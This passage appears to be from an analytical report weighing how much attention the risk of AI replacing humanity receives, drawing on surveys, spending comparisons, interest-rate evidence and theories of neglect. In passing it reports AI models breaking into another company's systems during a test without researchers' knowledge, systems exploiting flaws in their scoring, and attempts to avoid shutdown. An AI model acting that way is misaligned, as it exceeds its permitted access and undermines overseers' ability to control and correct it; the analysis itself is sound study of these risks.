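Opinion may have changed since December 2024, but there is little newer evidence. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on the Romanian site Playtech, reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, carried out between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent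 found it somewhat plausible. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The small sample gives a margin of error of about 9 or 10 percentage points, so 40 per cent is not clearly different from the earlier 34. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop development added to those who wanted to slow it.

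### Public notice

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, says that the people who warned of disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before summer 2026, while most of the attention went to AI's economic promise and economic dangers. Then in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other companies soon reported similar incidents.

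On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Two days after the resignation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

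This coverage was about replacement and extinction, unlike most earlier news about AI. In 1951 and much of 2025, a reader could follow the subject closely and hear mainly about what machines could do or whose jobs they might take. In September 2026, the main question in several national newspapers was whether people would lose control. Nobody seems to have published a count of articles, so it's hard to say how large the change was or how long it lasted.

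The most outspoken people are not a representative sample, either. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports on video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

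Many Americans already took the danger seriously in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from that month, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63 per cent thought it would probably advance beyond human control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent called them at least somewhat helpful. The article argues that people hear the warnings, agree with them and go back to using AI.

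People give up nothing by answering a poll, so these figures are poor evidence of how much they would give up to reduce the danger. Polls on policy are slightly better evidence. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, a survey by the AI Policy Institute found 83 per cent of Americans in favour of regulating AI or slowing it down. That figure combines two policies, so it would include a voter who only wants labels on deepfakes. The survey also found that 65 per cent thought American companies should pace development even if China didn't agree to do the same. This result is more useful because pacing development without China would require a real sacrifice.

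Estimates of AI risk in general can be mistaken for estimates of replacement risk. NDTV also reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years without more safeguards. But their definition of catastrophic harm was more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. Criminals with a good hacking tool might cause that much financial damage while humans remained in charge. The figure reflects concern about AI in general, and it matches the 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey only by coincidence.

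### Political time

Governments first visibly took up the subject in 2023. At a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm". Around the same time, President Biden ordered American companies to share safety-test results with the government before releasing powerful systems. 80,000 Hours notes that the Trump administration has also decided to treat AI as a possible threat to national security, though it seems sceptical that AI could cause a catastrophe.

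In July 2026, AI company employees issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thought this was too little, because the companies could stop without waiting for each other. The Los Angeles Times described policymakers "from Washington to Sacramento" racing to impose new rules.

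These events show that heads of government and of AI companies have heard of the danger, but not how much time politicians spend on it. A legislature could hold twenty hearings on AI and spend nineteen of them on jobs, chips and child safety. Measuring the time would mean going through the transcripts and counting the hours in which anyone discussed losing control of AI, which nobody seems to have done. Counting laws would have the same problem, and would also give a strict limit on training the same weight as a requirement to publish a safety plan.

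### How far present effort is from the proposed levels

Spending of $500 million a year would be half of what Shulman and Thornley suggest for AI, which is up to $10 billion over a decade. Counting companies' computing power, the world may already spend that much. But their proposal was for spending by the United States government, which pays only a small part of the present total.

Present spending is much further from the other standards. At the rate the American government proposed to spend on pandemics, a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone this century would justify $49 billion a year, about a hundred times the present figure. The present $500 million would match the pandemic ratio if the risk over the century were about 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, and the asteroid ratio if it were about 1 in 600,000. Anyone who defends the present level by comparison with other dangers has to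 believe that the risk is about that small, or that more money wouldn't reduce it. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent, 38 times the level at which $500 million would match the pandemic ratio. If true spending is $2 billion, the estimate is about nine times the matching level.

Jones's minimum of 1 per cent of American GDP, or about $310 billion a year, is at the top of the range. This would be about $280 million for each of the 1,100 workers in the count, and more than $100 million each even if there were 3,000. No researcher could supervise that much useful work, so a field anything like the present one could not spend the money.

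Hiring would take a long time to close the gap. At $500,000 a year per worker, including some computing power, $310 billion would employ 620,000 people. A field of 1,100 people growing by 25 per cent a year would take about 28 years to reach that size. If it doubled every year, it would take nine, which is still longer than many researchers expect to have.

The people who run the field's training programmes describe obstacles that money removes only slowly. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, which suggests that many people want to do this work. But newcomers need guidance from experienced researchers, who are hard to find, and some fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Grantmaking teams are so short of staff that they leave promising projects unfunded. If 60 grantmakers had to distribute $310 billion a year, each would be responsible for more than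 $5 billion.

The field could easily absorb a much smaller increase. Spending of $1 billion a year would give each of 3,000 workers about $330,000, enough for a salary and a modest amount of computing. A rise to several billion could pay for better computing access, higher salaries for senior people from other fields, and government bodies with more than a few dozen staff. So although the obstacles are a good argument against trying to spend $310 billion next year, they are a poor reason not to double or triple present effort.

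Large sums can also go to things other than researchers' wages. Safety groups could spend tens of billions of dollars on computing power, though they would have to bid for chips against companies that are already spending hundreds of billions, and they would need experiments worth running. A country could also slow AI development and accept the loss of output. If it gave up 1 per cent of GDP, it would match the spending Jones recommends without hiring anyone.

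The table compares each kind of attention with the standards from the earlier analysis. The money rows use the middle figure for worldwide spending, $500 million a year, which leaves out most computing costs. Analysts mostly calculated the sums it is compared with for the United States alone, so the gaps would be larger if the rows counted only American spending.

| Kind of attention | Present level | Standard | Present level compared with the standard |
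|---|---|---|---|
| Money | about $0.5 billion a year | $1 billion a year, the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | about a half |
| Money | about $0.5 billion a year | $49 billion a year, the pandemic ratio at a 1% risk | about 1/100 |
| Money | about $0.5 billion a year | $56 billion a year, Jones's short calculation after correction, at a 1% risk | about 1/110 |
| Money | about $0.5 billion a year | $310 billion a year, Jones's minimum | about 1/620 |
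| Working time | 1,100 to a few thousand people | just under 300 nuclear inspectors, or more than 10,000 staff at the US disease-control agency before 2025 | between the two |
| Research | 1–3% of AI papers | one-third of AI research budgets, as Bengio and colleagues propose | between 1/11 and 1/33, if papers follow budgets |
| Computing power | no published figure | the AI Futures Project's minimum of about 5%, rising to 25% | unknown |
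| Political time | no count of hours | "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war | unknown |
| Public notice | 53% of American adults think AI likely to destroy humanity | none proposed | no comparison possible |

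## Whether low attention shows that the prospect is unimportant

Someone could conclude from the gap between present spending and the proposed standards that the standards are wrong. On this view, societies usually notice what matters, so a prospect that gets little money and few staff probably matters little. People often reason this way, and they are often right. For example, someone who moves to a town where nobody boils the tap water can fairly assume that it is safe to drink.

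The strength of the argument depends on one comparison. Let *a* be the chance that a society would give the prospect this little attention if the danger were serious, and *b* the chance that it would do so if the danger were not. Then

odds after seeing the low attention = odds before × *a*/*b*.

Suppose a reader starts at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and sets *b* at 95 per cent. The estimate falls to about 0.6 per cent if societies overlook a serious danger 5 per cent of the time, but only to 5.5 per cent if they do so half the time.

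The argument also depends on the kind of attention. More than half of American adults told pollsters in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, so public attention was not low. The argument is stronger when applied to money and staff, because those committed to one problem can't be used on another.

### When other people's inattention is good evidence

Other people's judgement is most reliable when many of them judge independently, soon find out whether they were right, and gain by being right. Their judgement that the town's water is safe meets these conditions, because thousands of people drink it, bad water would make them ill within days, and they all want to stay well.

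Independence matters because it lets errors cancel out. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and none copies another, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the other hundred copy the first person, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. In the case of replacement, most people have made no judgement. A finance minister who has never considered the subject will give it no money without having judged the risk to be small. The researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey had to consider the risk, and 72 per cent of them wanted more safety research.

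Feedback is missing too, since nobody has seen a replacement happen or fail to happen. Without it, even experts can be confidently wrong. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but his experience was with conventional explosives. Nielsen suspects that many economists dismiss existential risk for a similar reason, as their training gives them little sense of what remains undiscovered in the physical world. He adds that physicists often have poor intuitions about economics.

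Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein overcame that kind of doubt by giving President Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials would split and why. Nielsen thinks people who worry about superintelligence can't easily do the same. If they can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. They may not want to publish it, and if it were convincing, people would act to prevent it. These are good reasons why a real danger might get little attention, but someone raising a false alarm could give them too.

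There is also little reward for correctly predicting human extinction, because the forecaster wouldn't be alive to profit from it, as a bank can from predicting a housing crash. Financial markets may still be the best place to look for informed judgement, because they have many traders, who get feedback daily and lose money when they are wrong.

### What interest rates should do

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published a market version of the argument in a forum post, *AGI and the EMH*. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. They reasoned that if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. People have little reason to save if they expect to be very rich or dead soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

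Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including their chance of dying), *g* is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly they want to keep their consumption steady. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31.

A higher risk of extinction raises ρ. If there were a 50 per cent chance that everyone would be dead next year, someone who borrowed $10 at no interest would repay it only if the world survived, so the expected repayment would be $5. Borrowing would be a bargain until the interest rate reached 100 per cent.

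Chow and colleagues then put forecasts of AI into a model based on this rule. They assumed that "transformative" AI would have a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30 per cent a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
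| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Without such AI, the model gives a rate of 2.8 per cent. The actual rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 per cent in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and not highly likely within 30 to 50. Another 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used interest rates and asset prices as evidence for the claim in its title.

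In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are fewer independent cases than there appear to be. An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), added inflation forecasts for 89 countries and found a similar link. But real rates in the original data never exceeded 5 per cent, so none of this shows how investors behave when they expect 30 per cent growth.

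The evidence on how people would respond to the prospect of extinction comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had been told something definite about their own lives, and investors have no similarly definite information about humanity's survival.

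### Why low rates are weak evidence

Low rates are evidence against confident forecasts of rapid change, but they are consistent with both a negligible risk and one that would justify a large budget. In the table's first row, a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the rate by only half a point, less than half of the model's error of 1.2 points for 2022. An extinction risk of 1 per cent over ten years would add about a tenth of a point, and even a 10 per cent risk spread over 30 years would add only about a third of a point. Neither of the model's cases covers a slow replacement that killed nobody and left growth at 5 per cent.

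Critics also doubted that anyone would trade on such a forecast, because investors who bet on rising rates would have to tie up their money until they were either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly mattered. Chow and colleagues replied that the bet would pay off as soon as other investors changed their minds, unless AI took over too suddenly for them to react. Someone who borrows to spend now can benefit even if other investors never change their minds.

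That reply works for an individual but not necessarily for the market price. The post estimates that a three-point rise in interest rates would cost owners of long-dated American government bonds about $1 trillion. A few thousand worried people borrowing against their houses wouldn't move a market of that size. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the post, adds that firms pay analysts to compare companies, but nobody pays one to find out whether the chance of doom is 1 or 10 per cent so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings.

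Market prices sometimes reveal information that the public doesn't have. Chow and colleagues recall that shares in lithium producers rose 461 per cent after hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, and that the economist Armen Alchian worked out from this rise that the bombs used lithium. But the people who bought those shares could spend their profits, which might not be true of people who bet on humanity's replacement.

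Even the direction of the effect is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones, a dollar may buy more satisfaction later, so people may want to save. Caleb Maresca's models produce both higher and lower rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own a share of AI before it replaces their labour, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. In a second paper, described by Blockworks, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

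### What rates and investment have done since

On 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years, in an interview published as Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The rate has risen about 1.15 points since the end of 2022, almost exactly the increase the model predicts for a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. But Halperin attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy, thought that AI companies' borrowing was probably adding to it, and said the level was still within historical norms.

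The natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about one point since 2020. If AI were behind the increase, rates should have risen when AI news arrived. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested this by adding up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over the three days around each major model release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the investment firm PIMCO found the same pattern over 43 release days. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that news about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise and Federal Reserve meetings explained none, so they call the increase a puzzle.

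The declines are hard to dismiss as chance. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier, but not around the 13 when they moved it later.

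In the simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that investors would think extinction or limitless wealth less likely after better-than-expected progress, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, such as AI gains going to rich households that save most of them, or faster growth making American government debt safer. The price of insurance against an American default didn't move as the debt explanation would suggest, and Andrews and Farboodi can't tell from their data which of the other explanations is right.

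These results undermine the idea that bond investors have ignored AI. They also make it hard to infer anything about danger from the level of rates, because good news about AI progress seems to push rates in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues expected. Central bankers disagree about how AI will affect rates too. Christensen and Rudebusch quote the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the natural rate, and say that the view of the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, implies a lower one.

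Investment seems to show much more confidence in AI. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But an investor can expect large profits without expecting AI to replace humanity. In an earlier version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi note that AI firms could profit by doing workers' jobs slightly more cheaply, with little effect on growth. Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, since investors would receive no dividends from a company that ended the world.

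### Why a real danger might get little attention

Inattention is weaker evidence that a danger is unimportant if there are known reasons why people neglect serious dangers. The American judge Richard Posner gave an economic reason in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's people could spend $10 billion on safety research worth $100 billion to the world. Its share of the benefit is only $4 billion, so it waits for somebody else to pay. Its politicians may also leave office long before the danger arrives.

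Free riding explains low attention in small countries better than in large ones. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures passed a cost-benefit test that counted only the benefits to Americans, so the United States had reason to fund it even if no other country contributed. The United States also pays for most asteroid defence, which protects everyone. Free riding may matter more among AI companies, because a company that slows down bears the whole cost in lost sales but shares the added safety with everyone.

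Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, emphasised the role of memory in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). Societies learn to manage common problems such as overfishing because the damage recurs and people remember it. They have no such memories of a rare catastrophe, and the worst kind would leave no survivors to learn from it. Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about such risks, although the public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers. Opinion on AI doesn't fit this prediction well, since American adults sound at least as worried in polls as AI researchers do in surveys. Voters haven't demanded much spending on the risk, which fits his account better.

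People may also take each other's calm as a sign of safety. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire as smoke began to fill the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reported it only 10 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each of these students had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, at least one person would have done so in about 98 per cent of groups.

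Each student in a silent group could see two others who seemed unconcerned, but those two were also watching the group to judge whether to worry, so their calm was almost no evidence about whether there was a real problem. Officials who have all noticed that nobody else is worried about AI could be in the same position.

Yudkowsky argued that people mainly learn from a fire alarm that they can leave without looking foolish. In Grace's (2021) restatement, he claimed that no future AI development will make the danger so clear that everyone knows it is acceptable to be alarmed. Grace thought he overstated this. People often ignore real fire alarms, and in one experiment they kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang. She accepted that people tend to be less cautious in groups, but didn't think changing this required a single signal.

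The smoke in Latané and Darley's experiment was harmless, so the students who stayed in the room were in no danger. The experiment showed that a group's calm can be uninformative, but not that it is mistaken.

### What the rise in attention in 2026 suggests

Someone who takes low attention as evidence that the danger isn't serious can easily explain the rise in attention in 2026 by saying that there was little to notice until OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. This explanation fits the timing well, but it also commits them to treating the new attention as evidence that the danger is serious.

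The smoke experiment better explains what happened in September. One researcher resigned with a public warning, colleagues who already held similar views spoke up within days, and then the heads of two leading companies called for slower development. Many of these people had known the relevant facts for months but seem to have been waiting for others to speak, as the students were. The high level of worry in the 2025 poll fits too, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without looking foolish. Yudkowsky's prediction fits less well, since warnings about extinction had become respectable enough for national newspapers, partly because of something AI systems had done.

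Wiener's account suggests that attention would surge after a memorable near miss. The Hugging Face incident was one, but the greatest burst of coverage came two months later, after a resignation. Posner's account explains little about the timing, because safety was as much a public good in June as in September. It does explain why company leaders asked for everyone to slow down together, and why discussion has grown faster than funding.

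Anthony Downs, an American economist, described how such bursts usually end. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he divided public concern into five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public doesn't.
2. An event alarms people, who are confident of solving it.
3. They learn what a solution would cost.
4. They grow bored or discouraged, and interest falls.
5. Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies set up during the alarm survive.

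Downs noted that conditions are often worse in the first stage of the cycle than when the public becomes alarmed, so attention may not follow severity even roughly. AI seems to have been through one cycle already. After the open letters and the British summit of 2023, most discussion for about two years was about money, though Britain's AI Security Institute survived. If 2026 is a revival of the same kind, interest should fall once people see what they would have to give up to slow AI down, but by October it was too early to tell.

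In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found a similar unevenness in government. American federal spending had far more tiny yearly changes, and far more enormous ones, than a bell curve would produce. Officials can follow only a few problems at a time, so they ignore most signals until the pressure becomes too great, and then overreact. If so, safety budgets and new laws would jump suddenly after years of little change. Attention to AI did jump in 2026, but there is no sign yet of a comparable jump in public spending. Neither the past neglect nor the size of any future jump in spending would be a good guide to the danger.

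### How far to lower the estimate

None of these explanations proves that replacement is a serious danger, because people would also neglect a danger that didn't exist. But they do raise *a*, the chance of seeing so little attention if the danger were real. Someone who sets *a* at 60 per cent and *b*, the same chance if the danger weren't real, at 90 per cent should lower an estimate of 10 per cent to about 7. To lower it to 1 per cent with the same *b*, they would have to think that societies neglect serious, unprecedented dangers only about 8 per cent of the time. Nobody has counted such cases, but the absence of feedback and reward makes a figure that low hard to defend.

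Even the smaller reduction may count the same evidence twice, because the forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the researchers in the surveys already knew how little governments were spending when they gave their estimates. A reader who starts from those estimates should therefore reduce them by less than a third, if at all. A reduction of a third would in any case make little difference to the comparison with other dangers, in which present spending is about a hundredth of what a 1 per cent risk would justify at the pandemic ratio.

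## What too much or too early attention would cost

Even a serious danger can get too much attention, or get it too soon. Attention takes people and money that could have gone elsewhere, and some kinds might bring the danger closer. In the condition Δ*p* × *L* > *c*, the cost *c* includes these losses as well as the money spent.

### Starting too early

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars can't become overpopulated until people have settled there and multiplied. The settlers would see the problem coming and would know far more about Mars than anyone does now.

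Robin Hanson has made a more general case for waiting. He thinks a small effort is enough until advanced systems are nearer, when people will know more about them. Early researchers can easily study the wrong kind of system. Much of the theory written before 2015 was about an idealised agent pursuing a fixed goal, whereas the leading systems of 2026 descend from programs that learned to predict text. Waiting also gives funders time to invest their money. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $2.65 million in 20 years.

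Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the forty-ninth to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He thought a better comparison with Mars was a plan to move the human race there without working out what people would breathe. Because the asteroid is certain to hit, we can't use that example to decide how much to do about an uncertain danger, but it does show that a distant date isn't enough reason to wait.

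The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2015 that some problems didn't depend on how future machines would work, so people could already study them. For example, a machine trained by rewards might seize control of the rewards instead of doing its task. Systems have since learned to exploit faults in how people score them, a milder form of the same problem.

Hanson and Alexander can both be right, because some preparation has to happen in sequence and some can wait. Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in eight years. A treaty with inspections needs two years of negotiation, one of ratification, and three of recruiting and training inspectors. More spending can't shorten those six years, so governments have to start within two. They also need 1,000 safety tests, each of which takes one person a year, and a thousand people could do them all in the eighth year. If better tools halve the cost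 of testing every year, tests that would cost $200 million today will cost about $1.6 million by then, so running them now would waste nearly all the money. But the testers need training first, and some of that training has to happen before the eighth year.

Not knowing the date strengthens the case for starting the slow work. If the systems have a one in ten chance of arriving in eight years and will otherwise take forty, governments that wait more than two years to start will be unprepared for the earlier date. Jones's 2025 model also supports spending on a danger 20 years away, though less per year than on a nearer one.

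*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers what can wait if AI compresses a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Extra spending on searching for drugs by hand can wait, because AI that speeds up drug discovery would soon swamp the early results. Most preparation for nanotechnology can wait too. Other problems need work beforehand:

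- A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country before anyone has a superintelligence that could help stop them.
- Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and Forethought expects major agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.
- Politicians and company heads hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office well before.
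- The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having it all. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

These deadlines depend on how fast things change. If AI took fifty years to produce a century of progress, governments would have time to renegotiate a space treaty.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to save some effort for later. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks or months after the first AGI-ready system exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their research. But a company could use that time well only if it already had trained researchers and somebody had the authority to delay the release.

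The objection that it's too early was much stronger in 2015 than it is in late 2026. Hanson's reason for waiting is much weaker now that researchers can study systems that solve olympiad problems and break into other companies' computers. The timing is still uncertain, as two similar questions in the latest AI Impacts survey produced answers of 2042 and 2098. Someone who trusts the later date could still put off most testing, but treaties and training take so long that even a modest chance of the earlier date is a reason to begin them now.

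### Crowding out present harms

Concern about superintelligence could also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes a quarrel over this between two research communities. AI ethics mostly studies present harms, while AI safety mostly studies loss of control and extinction. He expected to find each side accusing the other of distraction, but nearly all the complaints came from the ethics side. (He says his own heart is mostly on the safety side.)

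AI safety can gain attention without taking it from AI ethics if total attention grows. Suppose ethics gets 80 units of attention and safety gets 20. If safety doubles to 40 and the total stays the same, ethics falls to 60. If the publicity raises the total to 140, ethics rises to 100. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that suggest the total does grow. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the warnings of spring 2023, though much else changed that year. In the other, people who had first encountered safety concerns were more supportive of action on ethics.

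*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 that tested for such distraction in 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines, and everyone else read five with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

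The table gives the effects of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, since some effects would otherwise look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in rating | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | February | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | significant |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | June | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | significant |
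| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | significant |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | June | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | not significant |
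| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | +0.07 on a 10-point scale | not significant |

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction in these results, and it didn't reappear in June's larger sample. That sample had no Britons, so a difference between the countries might explain part of the change. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

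People can rate one problem as more serious without rating another as less serious, but a parliamentary committee with twenty hours for AI must divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Crowding out is most plausible where a resource is fixed, as committee hours are. Governments can reduce it by choosing measures that serve both purposes, such as having outside auditors check a system for biased lending decisions as well as for attempts to avoid being switched off.

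### Warnings that speed up AI

Some people who feared superintelligence helped create the companies that are now trying to build it. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had helped start. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

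This is good evidence that warnings affected who founded these companies and why, but weaker evidence that they made AI arrive sooner. Altman's remark was a short public post about a critic of his company, and he didn't estimate how long progress would otherwise have taken. Before OpenAI existed, Google, Facebook and Baidu were already hiring researchers who worked on the same methods. Still, OpenAI's decision to train ever larger language models and release ChatGPT probably brought some investment forward. If the world lost even two years of preparation as a result, that was a large loss, though nobody has measured it.

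*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats the claim that talk of existential risk among wealthy groups increases investment in the digital economy. But ChatGPT gave investors a simpler reason to put money into AI after 2022 by showing that millions of people would use it.

Further warnings probably have less of this effect in 2026 than in 2010. An early warning could persuade a rich person that a machine more capable than people was possible, but investors who already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year don't need persuading. Warnings may still influence governments. A minister who hears that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others may decide to race, while one who hears that nobody knows how to control it has more reason to seek limits. Safety research can also speed up AI development by making systems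 more useful, as in Gan's model, so funders need to consider what each project would make possible.

### Delaying the benefits

If attention slows AI down, people will have to wait longer for whatever good it would do. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth and longer lives. In the working version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

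yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Six times a yearly risk of 1 per cent is 6 per cent, which is below the threshold of 10 per cent, so society should start. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more, and society should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption.

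How long that takes depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption levels off. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, as Jones considers more plausible, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society shouldn't start using AI in either case, because the left side is then 12 per cent.

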